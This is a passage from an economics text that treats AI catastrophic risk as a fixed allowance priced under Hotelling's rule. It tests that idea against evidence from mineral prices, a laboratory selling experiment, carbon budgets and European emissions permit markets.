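In the earlier two-period example, the price of risk was about $5 trillion a unit. With damage of $3.4 trillion, the rent would be about $1.6 trillion. But that damage figure covers only Americans. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the value of a life is proportional to income, the worldwide damage would be about $14 trillion a unit. In the example, even the first small amount of risk brings benefits of only $10 trillion a unit, so the society should take no risk. The example's benefits are invented, but the comparison gives a rough threshold of $14 trillion of benefits per unit of risk,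 below which an allowance would have no scarcity value.

The true damage could be higher, since the calculation gives no weight to future generations. It also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction like the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse.

The damage component also grows as people get richer. In the first example from *The A.I. Dilemma*, with a coefficient of 2, consumption rises 57 percent in 4.5 years while the value of a year of life rises from six to ten times consumption. In dollars, the value of a year of life grows about 24 percent a year. A regulator could not conclude from a price of risk rising this fast that its allowance was running out.

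How much society should spend on safety depends on how much risk the spending removes and how much that reduction is worth. Jones assumes that the risk over ten years is 1 percent, that spending could eliminate half of it, and that spending a full year of national output would remove half of that avoidable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the best spending level falls to 8.3 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best spending level averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of them society should spend nothing because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

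### A falling hazard with no fixed total

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society that chooses its hazard rate each year, with no limit on the total risk over time. Better technology increases both possible consumption and danger, and society can give up some consumption to be safer. If it consumes a fraction x of what technology allows, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α x^β, where A is the level of technology. The paper assumes β is greater than α, so society can offset the danger of new technology while its consumption still grows.

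The best policy accepts risk until a further unit brings no more benefit than it does damage. Let C be consumption, u′(C) the value of a little more of it, and V the value of survival, measured in well-being. When society is giving up some consumption for safety, the condition works out to

h = C u′(C) / (βV).

Early on, people are poor and the future is worth relatively little, so society may give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. The hazard later falls because people value extra consumption less and survival more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

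With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, doubling consumption roughly halves the hazard that society should accept. If α is 1, β is 2 and technology improves by 3 percent a year, the hazard eventually falls by about 1 percent a year. If it fell at that rate from a peak of 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative hazard from then on would be 0.1, which implies a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe. With logarithmic utility, the hazard falls too slowly for the cumulative hazard to stay finite, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

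The hazard can also fall over time on a Hotelling path, because the allowance is limited. Here, however, past risks don't count against an allowance, and the price includes no scarcity rent. A falling hazard is therefore poor evidence that a society is rationing a fixed total.

In the model, slower development can also waste allowance, because danger that comes from the level of technology, like Gan's state hazard, builds up for longer when progress is slow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually positive and may be high. Below that rate, slowing down further reduces consumption and adds risk. Gan's ceilings paper has a similar result for AI. When safety research achieves nothing, a rule that stretches takeoff from 18 to 30 months by limiting research raises the chance of catastrophe by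 5.4 percentage points.

This argument for speed holds only if safety keeps up with danger. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates. The acceleration makes the cumulative hazard infinite rather than finite, so no finite allowance would be enough.

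## Evidence from mineral markets and a laboratory experiment

Nobody has yet rationed AI risk, so evidence on whether people follow Hotelling's rule has to come from other fixed stocks. Mining has the longest record, with prices for some metals and fuels going back to 1870. Most of those prices show no lasting rise, but this is only indirect evidence against the rule, which applies to the scarcity rent and not the whole price. Extraction costs make up much of the rest, and good data on them are hard to find.

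### Prices since 1870

Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse made the first systematic study of long-run mineral prices in their 1963 book *Scarcity and Growth*. They found no clear upward trend in inflation-adjusted prices from 1870 to 1957, even though extraction had been speeding up for decades. In a 1982 study of eleven metals and fuels with data up to 1978, Margaret Slade found that many of the prices followed a U shape, falling until the 1960s and then rising.

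Slade's explanation was that better technology lowers extraction costs, while depletion and the rising rent push the price up and eventually outweigh those savings. Suppose a mineral sells for $100, of which $95 is extraction cost and $5 is rent. If the cost falls by 2 percent a year and the rent rises by 5 percent, the price falls for 29 years, to about $75, and doesn't get back to $100 until year 52. The rent follows Hotelling's rule the whole time, but anyone watching only the price during those first 29 years would think the mineral was becoming more plentiful.

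The U shape did not hold up well in later work, which John Livernois reviews in *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*. With data up to 1991, Peter Berck and Michael Roberts found that most of the prices wandered without returning to any stable trend, so a U that fits past prices does not help predict future ones. Junsoo Lee, John List and Mark Strazicich did find trends, but only between sudden breaks, and more of the trends pointed down than up. Then, from 2001 to 2007, almost all the prices rose sharply. Copper rose by 26 percent a year and nickel by 36 percent, much too fast to be explained by a rent growing at the rate of interest. *The optimal extraction of exhaustible resources*, published by the Minneapolis Fed, calls the failure of standard models to account for such swings the "Hotelling puzzle".

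Gaudet (2007), in *Natural resource economics under the rule of Hotelling*, plotted yearly price changes for ten minerals and fuels up to 2004. The data start in 1870 for copper, lead, zinc, coal and petroleum, and between 1880 and 1920 for the others. The changes were often large, but their average did not differ significantly from zero for any of the ten. Lin and Wagner (2007), in *Steady-state growth in a Hotelling model of resource extraction*, likewise found no trend in price growth for any of fourteen minerals between 1974 and 2004.

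Some of the apparent fall in real mineral prices may be a measurement error, because standard price indices overstate inflation. Peter Svedberg and John Tilton corrected for this and found that the real price of copper rose between 1870 and 2000 instead of falling.

Still, no such correction could reconcile the record with rents that rose without interruption at the rate of interest. A rent of $5 in 1870, growing at 5 percent a year, would have reached about $3,450 by 2004. Either rents were close to zero throughout, or something repeatedly pushed them back down. Shorter records provide little evidence because the expected price increase is small. If a $100 price in 1970 included the same $5 rent and costs stayed constant, the price would have risen to only about $121 by 2004. An increase of 0.6 percent a year is easy to miss in a price that often moves by 20 percent.

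### Looking for the rent itself

Slade and Thille's *Whither Hotelling* (2009) divides tests of the rule into descriptive and structural ones. Descriptive tests look for patterns in the data, as the price studies do. Structural tests use data on costs and output to estimate the rent, then check how fast it grows. They test the rule more directly, but they depend on a model of the mine's costs, so a test may fail because the cost model is wrong.

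Economists often study Canadian nickel because one company, INCO, dominated world supply from the 1950s to the 1970s. Robert Cairns estimated that scarcity rent was at most 5 percent of the metal's value, which is unsurprising because Canada's known reserves were about 70 times its yearly extraction. K. R. Stollery's estimate of the rent rose fairly steadily from 1947 to 1974, as Hotelling's rule predicts. But the market price rose in step with it, so the estimated rent could equally have been the markup of a company with little competition. Gregory Ellis and Robert Halvorsen later separated scarcity rent from markup and attributed most of the gap between price and cost to market power.

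Data from individual mines have fit the rule less well. Scott Farrow used confidential monthly records from an underground mine for 1975 to 1981 to estimate the interest rate that its rent implied, and the estimates were consistently negative. Denise Young's data from fourteen Canadian copper mines didn't fit the rule either. In 1997 Slade and Thille reanalyzed Young's data, allowing for the riskiness of copper prices, and could no longer reject the rule. They warned, however, that their test had little statistical power.

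Economists have also tested the rule against what investors pay for minerals still in the ground. Under the rule, a barrel of oil pumped in twenty years has the same present value as one sold today, so an oil field should be worth today's net price times the number of barrels. If oil sells for $60 and costs $20 to pump, each barrel underground should be worth $40. Merton Miller and Charles Upton tested this with the share prices of American oil and gas companies. Each extra dollar of net price added about 90 cents to the value of a barrel in the ground, close to the full dollar that the rule predicts. In newer data it added only about 50 cents, and Morris Adelman found a similar figure in actual sales of reserves. Graham Davis and Cairns attribute the gap to an oversimplified model of production. Reservoir pressure limits how fast oil can flow, so owners can't choose freely when to sell,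 and this makes their reserves less valuable.

The most favorable evidence for the rule in the review comes from old-growth forests in the American Pacific Northwest. The trees are several hundred years old, so for practical purposes nobody can replace them. Logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut a tract, and because they pay for the felling themselves, the winning bid is close to a pure scarcity rent. Livernois, Henry Thille, and Xianqiang Zhang tested whether the bids followed a version of the rule that also counts the value of the land under the trees. The data implied a plausible interest rate of 8.6 percent, but the bids were so volatile that this test, too, had little power.

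Timber was better than ore for testing Hotelling's rule because auctions revealed the rent and there were no ancient forests left to discover. A tradable risk allowance would partly share both advantages. Its market price would be public and the law would fix the total, though estimates of how much remained could still change.

Hart and Spiro (2011) conclude in *The elephant in Hotelling's room* that scarcity rents on oil and coal were marginal or nonexistent in the past and almost certainly did not dominate prices when they wrote. An oil price far above the cost of pumping doesn't prove them wrong, since a cartel such as OPEC can produce the same gap. However, Norman and Schlenker found that oil futures lost value when the Waxman–Markey climate bill became more likely to pass. This suggests that the rent isn't quite zero, because weaker demand decades from now affects today's oil price mainly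 through the rent.

Livernois concludes that scarcity rent may have been the least important influence on mineral prices so far, but that nothing in the price record is inconsistent with Hotelling's rule, because other forces could have hidden its effect. If almost any price path is consistent with the rule, though, price paths can't provide much support for it.

### Why the rule fails in mining

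Oil and mining companies keep finding new deposits. In 1987 the US Geological Survey thought there was at most a 5 percent chance that 222 billion barrels of oil or more remained to be discovered and developed. Over the next two decades the world produced 478 billion barrels, and proved reserves at the end were still above 1,000 billion. Each unexpected discovery lowers the rent, which then starts rising again from the lower level. Livernois simulated a market that followed the rule but had four such surprises, falling extraction costs and some random noise. For the first fifty or sixty of the hundred periods, the rule's effect was hardly visible in the price.

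In *Optimal Exploration and Price Paths of a Nonrenewable Commodity with Stochastic Discoveries*, Ekeland, Schlenker and colleagues identify another problem with testing the rule on past prices. When discoveries are random, the rule holds only on average over all possible futures, including those in which explorers run out of places to look. But the available price histories come from periods when unexplored areas remained. In those periods, the expected price can rise more slowly than the interest rate but not faster, so a test may reject the rule even if every owner is following it.

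A government can increase the risk allowance, even though no one can discover more of it as they can with ore. In the earlier example without a safe substitute, the price of risk doubles from $5 trillion to $10 trillion a unit in 14 years, as the society uses five of its ten units. If the government then unexpectedly restores the balance to ten, the price drops back to $5 trillion. If it did this every 14 years, always by surprise, the rent would still rise at the discount rate between resets, but the price would have no long-run trend, and after 70 years the society would have used 25 units of a supposedly fixed ten. A flat price in mining can be good news, because there may be more ore than people thought, but here it would mean that the society had repeatedly broken its own limit.

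Technology has also held mineral prices down by making extraction cheaper. John Cuddington and Diana Moss estimated that the cost of finding natural gas in the United States rose by 2.7 percent a year, but would have risen by about 22 percent a year without new technology. Livernois doubts that cheaper extraction fully explains falling mineral prices, since they fell relative to other prices while technology was improving in the rest of the economy too.

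A unit of risk has no extraction cost, but its price has a damage component instead. Safety research reduces the number of units that a release uses. It doesn't directly reduce the damage component, because a given chance of catastrophe is equally bad whichever model it comes from. If the number of units used by a typical release falls by 10 percent a year while the price per unit rises by 5 percent, the bill for that release falls by 5.5 percent a year, even though units are becoming scarcer.

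Depletion counteracts technical progress because the remaining ore is poorer. In Canadian asbestos mining, technology alone would have raised productivity by 76 percent between 1953 and 1982, but worsening ore cut the gain to 13 percent. Lin and Wagner built a model in which technical progress exactly offsets the effects of depletion and growing demand, so the price stays flat. Their data supported the model for eight of fourteen minerals. A flat price is compatible with Hotelling's reasoning, but a market with no scarcity rent could also produce one. Unlike ore, which gets poorer with depletion, a risk allowance need not become more harmful per unit as it is used up.

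Most metals stay in use after extraction, so demand for new copper, for example, weakens once enough is in circulation. Gaudet points out that the market price can then fall while the rent on copper in the ground rises at the rate of interest. Trained AI models are partly similar. The hazard of training a model ends once the model exists, and the model can provide benefits for years, so demand for new training risk may weaken as good models accumulate. But unlike copper in use, which requires no further extraction, a running model still adds state hazard.

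Market power flattens the price path because a monopolist starts with a higher price and raises it more slowly. A regulator that assigned the allowance itself would have no reason to do this. But if a few companies owned most of a tradable allowance, they could hold some back to keep its price high or competitors out. This would delay use of the allowance, just as a mining monopoly makes ore last longer.

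The evidence on insecure ownership applies more closely to a risk allowance. Before 1973, oil companies in the Middle East expected the host governments to take over their fields, so they had reason to pump quickly. Oil prices quadrupled between 1973 and 1977. Some economists attribute this less to the OPEC cartel than to the transfer of the oil to governments that could wait to pump it. AI companies that doubted whether a regulator would honor their unused risk allowance would have the same reason to use it quickly.

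Cairns's simpler explanation is that mining companies don't think about scarcity rent when they decide how much to produce, and focus instead on volatile markets, new technology and cost control. This is hard to test with market data because nobody can observe what the companies expected at the time.

### Two sellers in a laboratory

An experiment can test whether people follow the rule when there are no discoveries, new technology or extraction costs. *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule* (van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans, 2011) reports such an experiment with 136 participants, mostly students, at the University of Amsterdam.

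In each round, two participants each had a stock of an imaginary resource to sell over six periods. The price was 372 minus the number of units the two sold that period, extraction cost nothing, and earnings collected 10 percent interest per period. Each seller had 170 units in some sessions and 480 in the others. Participants first practiced selling a limited stock without a competitor, then competed with unlimited stocks. They then played ten rounds of the full game for money, each against a new opponent.

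If stocks were unlimited, two sellers who each maximized their own profit would in theory arrive at a price of 124. The scarcity rent is the amount by which the price exceeds 124, and in equilibrium it rises by 10 percent a period. The table compares the equilibrium rents with those implied by the participants' average sales.

| Period | Rent under the rule, 170 units each | Actual rent, 170 units each | Rent under the rule, 480 units each | Actual rent, 480 units each |
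|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149 | 146 | 68 | 56 |
| 2 | 164 | 167 | 75 | 69 |
| 3 | 180 | 183 | 83 | 78 |
| 4 | 198 | 202 | 91 | 90 |
| 5 | 218 | 218 | 100 | 106 |
| 6 | 240 | 231 | 110 | 131 |

Participants with small stocks came close to the rule, and their rent rose by an average of 9.5 percent a period. Pairs with large stocks sold 192 units in the first period instead of 180, and this 7 percent excess pushed their rent 18 percent below the equilibrium path. Because they had less left to sell, their rent then rose by an average of 19 percent a period. In periods two to five, they still sold more than was optimal for their remaining stock.

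van Veldhuizen and Sonnemans put this down to attention. When a stock will last a long time, planning its use is harder and brings a smaller reward. In equilibrium, each extra unit in a seller's stock should raise current sales by about a third of a unit or slightly more. With small stocks it raised them by 0.43 units, and with large stocks by only 0.19. The data gave no clear support to a second part of the theory, that owners of large stocks concentrate on their competitors instead. The journal version, *Nonrenewable Resources, Strategic Behavior and the Hotelling Rule* (2018), keeps the main finding that people with large stocks sell too much early on.

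Misunderstanding the task is an unlikely explanation. When participants had a limited stock and no competitor, half of them earned within about 4 percent of the maximum. Even then, they sold about 2 percent too much on average over the first five periods.

The experiment shows regulators that people can overuse a stock early even without new discoveries or falling costs. The participants knew the size of the stock, the price formula and the final period, yet those with plenty still sold too much at the start. A society that has just set its risk allowance is in a similar position. In the example without a substitute, it starts by using half a unit a year from an allowance of ten, which would seem enough for twenty years. An early excess of 7 percent would be very hard to notice, because estimates of AI risk are far less precise than that.

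The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to an AI risk allowance. Participants had two minutes for each decision, while a regulator could hire economists to calculate the path. But each participant collected the earnings from all six periods, whereas an official who approves a risky release may leave office long before the allowance runs short. That could make early overuse worse than in the laboratory. Each seller also had a private stock, so the experiment did not test what happens when several companies draw on one allowance.

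No sale in the experiment could end the game, so participants never had to weigh a possible catastrophe or decide whether surviving one period entitled them to take more risk in the next. They also started every round with a full stock and could learn from their mistakes, a chance that a society with a single lifetime allowance would not have.

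## Evidence from carbon budgets and emissions allowances

Climate policy is a closer comparison for AI risk than mining is. Governments have agreed on limits to global warming, and economists can convert such a limit into a fixed total of carbon dioxide emissions. Like a risk allowance, that total comes from a policy decision and depends partly on how much risk people will tolerate. Several governments also run markets in emissions permits, whose prices can be compared with Hotelling's rule.

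### From risk tolerance to a carbon budget

Peak warming depends mostly on total carbon dioxide emissions and hardly at all on their timing. *The safe carbon budget* (van der Ploeg, 2018) uses this to convert a temperature limit into a limit on total emissions. In its main estimate, warming would have peaked at 1.276°C if emissions had stopped in 2015, and each further trillion tonnes of carbon adds 2°C. Keeping warming to 2°C therefore allows a further 362 billion tonnes of carbon, or 1,327 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

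But carbon may warm the planet more than this estimate suggests, so a cautious society needs a smaller budget. Its size depends on the society's risk tolerance, meaning the chance it accepts of exceeding 2°C. A tolerance of one third gives a budget of 1,228 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, 10 percent gives 994 billion and 1 percent gives 766 billion. The choice of climate estimates matters as much as the tolerance. With another published set, a tolerance of 10 percent gives 1,305 billion tonnes, more than the main estimate allows at one third.

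The best carbon price has the same two parts as the price of AI risk. The damage component is the present value of the economic losses that one more tonne will cause, and it grows with the world economy at 2 percent a year. The scarcity rent, called the "Hotelling component" in an earlier version of the paper (van der Ploeg 2017), grows at the real interest rate of 4.4 percent. For a budget of 994 billion tonnes, the damage component starts at $12 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the rent at $10. When fossil fuel use ends 49 years later, the price is $119, and the rent makes up nearly three quarters of it.

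The table compares this price with three alternatives.

| What the carbon price includes | Starting price ($ per tonne) | Yearly growth | Fossil fuel use ends after | Total emissions (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and rent | 22 | 3.1%, rising to 3.7% | 49 years | 994 |
| Damage only | 12 | 2% | 78 years | 2,328 |
| Rent only | 16 | 4.4% | 47 years | 994 |
| Damage multiplied by 2.8 | 34 | 2% | 56 years | 994 |

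A government that ignores the scarcity rent emits more than twice its budget, and warming reaches 2.6°C. A government that ignores damage stays within the budget, but its carbon price is too low at first and too high later, so too many emissions come early. A permit market with no carbon tax would have the same problem, because companies would pay for the scarcity of permits but not for the damage. Companies that traded shares of a risk allowance would likewise take risks too early unless they also paid for expected damage.

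The last row shows another way to stay within the budget. Van der Ploeg thinks the usual damage estimates are too low because they leave out tipping points, such as the irreversible loss of an ice sheet. A government could raise its damage estimate until total emissions fit the budget, and the price would then start higher and rise more slowly. This works better if each tonne does more harm than the usual estimates suggest. A rent makes more sense if the danger comes from crossing a threshold, because a tonne emitted early brings the threshold just as close as one emitted late.

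Likewise, someone who thinks society undervalues its own survival should raise the damage component of AI risk, but that view alone does not justify a fixed allowance.

Fixed limits also reduce welfare because they don't respond to new information. The economists Fitzpatrick and Kelly studied fixed temperature targets and estimated the loss at 5 percent. Van der Ploeg thinks this loss may be worth accepting for a target simple enough to make governments act.

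### Carbon prices that rise too fast

Carbon prices in many climate models rise faster than they would under Hotelling's rule, so the models schedule too much of the emissions reduction for later. In *The cost-efficiency carbon pricing puzzle*, Gollier (2024) examined 767 model runs from the database of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Between 2020 and 2050, the carbon price in these runs rose by an average of 7.04 percent a year after inflation, with a median of 5.7 percent.

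If the cost of avoiding a tonne of emissions rises 7 percent a year, a tonne that costs $100 to avoid in 2020 costs $761 to avoid in 2050. That later cost is worth $271 in 2020 when discounted at 3.5 percent, the rate Gollier considers efficient. Avoiding the tonne in 2020 rather than 2050 would therefore save $171.

Gollier says the gap arises because the models take emissions targets for particular dates as given and find the prices that would meet them. The targets probably reflect political reluctance to charge a high price now. High discount rates may also explain part of the gap, since some of the IPCC's published carbon prices assume a rate of 5 percent.

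Uncertainty justifies some of the extra growth. If natural decay of carbon dioxide is negligible, Gollier's risk-adjusted version of Hotelling's rule is

g = r_f + φπ,

where g is the growth rate of the expected carbon price and r_f is the risk-free interest rate. The premium π is the extra return that investors demand for an asset as risky as the whole economy. The number φ measures how strongly the cost of cutting emissions moves with people's consumption: if consumption turns out 1 percent higher than expected, the cost of cutting one more tonne is φ percent higher.

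In Gollier's model of the European Union, r_f is 1.18 percent, φ is 1.16 and π is 2.11 percent, so the formula gives about 3.6 percent. The full model gives 3.5 percent because it includes rare economic disasters, whose effect the formula only approximates.

The sign of φ depends on what is uncertain. When economic growth is uncertain, permits tend to be worth most in a boom, because emissions are high, and φ is positive. But if clean technology disappoints, or scientists find that the budget must be smaller, permits become expensive when people are poorer. An unused permit then acts as insurance, and its price should grow more slowly than the risk-free rate. Uncertainty about growth has the larger effect in Gollier's calculation because the cost of cutting emissions is small relative to the economy.

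The insurance effect might be stronger for AI risk. If safety research failed, the price of risk would be high and society would also miss out on many of AI's benefits. Unused allowance would be especially valuable then, which is a reason to start with a higher price and let it rise more slowly.

Gollier also calculates the cost of starting with too low a carbon price. The model has two 15-year periods, and the European Union must cut its total emissions over those 30 years from about 115 billion tonnes to 49 billion.

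| Carbon price, 2021–2035 ($ per tonne) | Expected price, 2036–2050 ($ per tonne) | Yearly growth | Share of cuts made in the first period | Lasting loss of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 443 | 16.0% | 0% | 1.51% |
| 100 | 415 | 9.5% | 6% | 1.35% |
| 150 | 392 | 6.4% | 12% | 1.26% |
| 213.5 (best) | 362 | 3.5% | 19% | 1.22% |

A price that grows by 6.4 percent a year, close to the model average, leads to over a third less effort in the first period than is optimal, but raises the cost of the whole transition by only 3 percent. Keeping the price at its early 2021 level of $40 raises the cost by 24 percent. A steep price path is therefore good evidence that effort is coming too late, but the delay may add little to the total cost, as was true of the even split in the two-period example.

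Even under the best plan, the carbon price won't necessarily grow at a steady 3.5 percent a year. Because the budget is fixed, surprises about the economy and technology change the price. The growth rate between Gollier's two periods has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, so growth of 6 percent a year could be due to chance.

### When the harm comes later

Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Steering the Climate System*, argued that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted early uses up less of the limit than one emitted late, because the climate warms slowly after carbon dioxide enters the air. Hotelling's rule assumes that both use up the same amount. If they are right, the cheapest policy would delay emissions cuts and allow larger total emissions. In their main scenario, the carbon price stays near zero until 2075 and later peaks and falls, instead of rising at the interest rate throughout.

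Mattauch, Millar and colleagues (2018), in an extended comment under the same title, objected that the delay was about ten times too long. After a burst of emissions, the oceans and land slowly absorb some of the carbon dioxide, which reduces warming, while the climate slowly adjusts to what remains in the air, which increases it. These effects roughly cancel out, so warming levels off after about ten years.

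In the 2017 model, a burst of emissions took 21 years to cause half the warming it would cause in a century, but it took less than two years in all 288 combinations of standard carbon and temperature models. With the standard physics, the carbon price started about ten times higher than in the 2017 model and rose at roughly the interest rate. Mattauch, Matthews and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the version of this analysis published in the *American Economic Review*.

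In their reply, Lemoine and Rudik (2020) noted that their original paper had also tested a more realistic carbon model, which produced a price path very similar to their critics'. They maintained that inertia still matters because it lowers the starting price by 42 percent and the total cost of cutting emissions by 39 percent. The remaining disagreement is therefore mainly about how high the price should start, and less about how fast it should rise.

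A delay matters less for a risk allowance, because the allowance covers all time. If a developer publishes a model that becomes dangerous only after ten years, when criminals learn how to use it, the hazard still counts in full. Delay helps only if people use the time to reduce the danger, for example by building defenses. This would be like carbon leaving the air before it has done its damage.

### Why permit prices should rise at the interest rate

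In a permit market, the government issues a limited number of permits, and companies must hand one in for each tonne they emit. As the economist Tom Tietenberg wrote in 1985, "the permits are an exhaustible resource; once used, they are withdrawn from circulation". Permits cost nothing to extract, so their whole price is scarcity rent, which makes them a cleaner test of Hotelling's rule than minerals.

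Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, showed that the permit price rises at the interest rate if companies can both save permits for later (banking) and use later permits early (borrowing). Cronshaw and Brown-Kruse (1996), in *Regulated Firms in Pollution Permit Markets with Banking*, studied banking without borrowing. In that case, companies bank permits only if the price rises at the interest rate. If it rises more slowly, they bank none, and they cannot use later permits early.

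The date when permits are issued can therefore affect the cost of reducing emissions. *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* (Hasegawa and Salant, 2015) gives the extreme case of a government that issues every permit in the last period. Companies have no permits to bank, so they must cut emissions too much early on, and the same total reduction costs more than necessary.

But the government doesn't have to issue all the permits on the first day. Susanne Schennach showed that in the American market for sulfur dioxide permits, different schedules lead to the same prices and emissions if companies always have enough permits to follow the path they would have chosen anyway. A regulator could likewise release a risk allowance in yearly installments. This would limit how much risk companies could take in the first few years, and it would do no economic harm if the total released always covered the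 risk that the best path would have used by then.

### The first European permits

Permits from the first phase of the European carbon market became worthless by the end of 2007 because there were too many and companies could not carry them into the next phase. Within the phase, companies could save permits for later or borrow from future allocations.

Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, report that the European carbon price rose from €8 in January 2005 to between €25 and €30. In April 2006, the first official figures showed that companies had emitted 4 percent less in 2005 than their permits allowed. The price fell sharply within days and later declined toward zero, while permits for the next phase rose to as much as €20.

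That price gap is the clearest evidence of what the ban did. Both kinds of permit covered one tonne of carbon dioxide and differed only in their dates. If companies had been allowed to carry permits forward, a 2007 permit could never have been much cheaper than a 2008 one, because its owner could have saved it to use in 2008.

Alberola and Chevallier also ran a formal test on daily prices from July 2005 to May 2007, and rejected Hotelling's rule both before and after the April 2006 crash. This test is less convincing, because interest came to roughly 0.01 percent a day while the standard deviation of daily price changes was more than 5 percent. Their regression, as they describe it, also relates percentage changes in the price to the interest rate multiplied by the price, so the coefficient they looked for would not appear even if the price had followed the rule exactly.

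The ban cannot be the only reason for such results. Alberola and Chevallier report that Helfand and colleagues rejected the rule for American sulfur dioxide permits too, although companies could bank those without limit.

Governments banned the transfer because they had set the next phase's limits separately, to meet their Kyoto Protocol targets, and old permits would have allowed emissions above those limits. France and Poland initially planned to allow it but dropped the plan in negotiations with the European Commission. A lifetime risk allowance avoids this conflict because any unit a company saves is already part of the total, but a regulator that set a new allowance every three years would face it again.

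Carrying units forward also keeps a small surplus from lowering the price much. In the example without a safe substitute, the society uses 1.39 of its ten units of risk in the first three years. If developers turned out to need 4 percent less than that and saved the unused units, the price of risk would fall by about 0.6 percent. If the unused units instead expired after three years, the price would fall to zero as the deadline approached.

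### Short-sighted companies and changing rules

Companies in the European market have been able to keep unused permits for later phases since 2008, but the price hasn't risen steadily. Tietjen, Lessmann and Pahle (2021) report in *Hedging and temporal permit issuances in cap-and-trade programs* that it fell from €30 in 2008 to well below €10 in 2012 and stayed there until early 2018. It then climbed to about €25.

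The financial crisis explains much of the fall, because it made emissions lower than expected. The rent should then have started rising again from its new, lower level, as it would after a mineral discovery, but it did not for several years.

Bocklet (2021), in *Essays on the Market Design of the EU Emissions Trading System*, tried to reproduce permit prices from 2013 to 2019, when they quadrupled. A model of fully rational companies failed to do so until Bocklet and a co-author, Martin Hintermayer, added two features, neither of which was enough alone: companies planned only ten years ahead, and they had to hold some permits in advance as protection against price changes.

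Short planning horizons can keep prices low when there is a surplus, because companies ignore scarcity beyond the horizon. If a risk allowance were meant to last many decades, companies with a ten-year horizon would ignore most future demand. The price would start too low, as it did for participants with large stocks in the Amsterdam experiment.

Tietjen and colleagues model coal-burning power companies that hold permits as protection against scarcity. Scarcity would hurt the companies' profits but raise the value of their saved permits, so they accept a return below the interest rate. In a simulation of the European market, the price falls until some time between 2025 and 2030 and then rises. Gollier's investors, by contrast, demand an extra return for holding permits, so the growth rate of a permit price depends partly on who owns the permits.

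Governments also changed the total number of permits. Reforms in 2015 and 2018 created a reserve that takes surplus permits off the market, canceled some of those permits for good and made the yearly cap shrink faster. The reserve alone only postpones the use of permits. Bocklet estimates that the faster reduction in the cap removes 9 billion permits over time and cancellation about 2 billion, which makes the faster reduction the main cause of higher prices.

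These reforms rewarded companies that had saved permits, but a government that later raised the total would hurt those companies. Permit owners therefore have to guess what the government will do as well as how scarce permits will be. For AI risk, governments could easily face political pressure to raise the total, because a high permit price would mean that companies were giving up valuable projects.

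Benmir, Roman and Taschini (2025), in *Weitzman Meets Taylor*, found that the European carbon price varied about eighty times as much between 2013 and 2019 as it would have if regulators had set it equal to the damage from one more tonne of emissions. Changes in the cost of cutting emissions contributed most to this variation. Energy prices, expectations about climate policy and changes in the supply of permits each contributed less, in roughly equal amounts.

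Any fixed total would cause some of that instability, because it adds a scarcity rent to the price, whereas a price based on damage has no such rent and changes slowly. The extra fluctuations also seem to do little direct harm. They cost about 0.006 percent of consumption a year in the model, although uncertain prices can also discourage companies from investing in cleaner technology.

Benmir and colleagues propose a rule that would automatically adjust the cap when emissions or the cost of cutting them differed from expectations. In their model, the rule reduces price volatility by 55 percent. This could work well for carbon, since a few extra tonnes do little harm. A similar rule for a risk allowance would allow a higher chance of catastrophe whenever safety proved expensive, which the allowance is supposed to prevent. A regulator that wants a firm limit on total risk therefore has to accept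 an unstable price.

### Counting tonnes and estimating risk

Permit markets can work because companies and governments can measure emissions in tonnes. Climate science is uncertain, but van der Ploeg's method accounts for that uncertainty when the government converts its risk tolerance into a carbon budget. A power station can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns, and the result stays the same if new science changes the budget.

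A risk allowance has no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, because new evidence can change estimates of how much risk has already been used as well as how much remains. In 2006, a 4 percent surplus of allowances was enough to start the collapse of the European carbon price, and estimates of AI risk are uncertain by much more than 4 percent. Permits for computing power would be easier to count, but the risk per permit would change as algorithms and safety methods improved.

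An AI developer would also need to hold enough allowance before training began. Most emissions programs let companies hand in their permits after the end of the year, and a program run by several northeastern American states has allowed up to three years, so a company that emits more than it planned can buy the missing permits later. If AI developers could do the same, there might be nobody left to enforce the requirement after a catastrophe, and after a safe year the developer would have an incentive to argue that the risk had been small.

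## What could be observed as a sign that the allowance is growing scarce

Nobody can observe the scarcity rent directly, so a regulator that rationed AI risk would have to infer it from market prices, its own decisions or estimates of how much risk remains. Most of the numbers people quote about AI risk do not measure scarcity.

### A test for scarcity signals

A signal that measures the rent should fall if the legislature doubles the allowance overnight. Every AI model would be as dangerous as before, and a catastrophe would destroy just as much, but risk would be less scarce. In the earlier example without a safe substitute, the rent would fall from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion a unit. A signal that stayed the same or rose would be measuring the danger or the damage instead.

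Greater fear of catastrophe can even lower the rent. As in the two-period example, a society that expects more damage wants to take less risk, so its allowance becomes less scarce.

The rent rises even when everything goes to plan, doubling every 14 years at a discount rate of 5 percent. A regulator should therefore worry only if a signal rises much faster than that or jumps.

### Permits to take risk

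The most direct signal would be the price of a tradable permit for one unit of risk, but no government issues such permits. Companies would bid for them according to what they could do with them, and the price would fall if the government issued more.

Even this price would overstate the rent if companies paid nothing for expected damage, because they would then bid up to the full benefit of the last unit. In the two-period example with damage of $2 trillion a unit, permits for ten units would sell this year for $4.88 trillion a unit, although the rent is $2.93 trillion. With damage of $6 trillion a unit, they would still sell for $4.88 trillion, although the rent would be zero and the society would do better to leave two units unused. If the regulator charged for damage separately, companies would subtract the charge from their bids, and the permit price would equal the rent.

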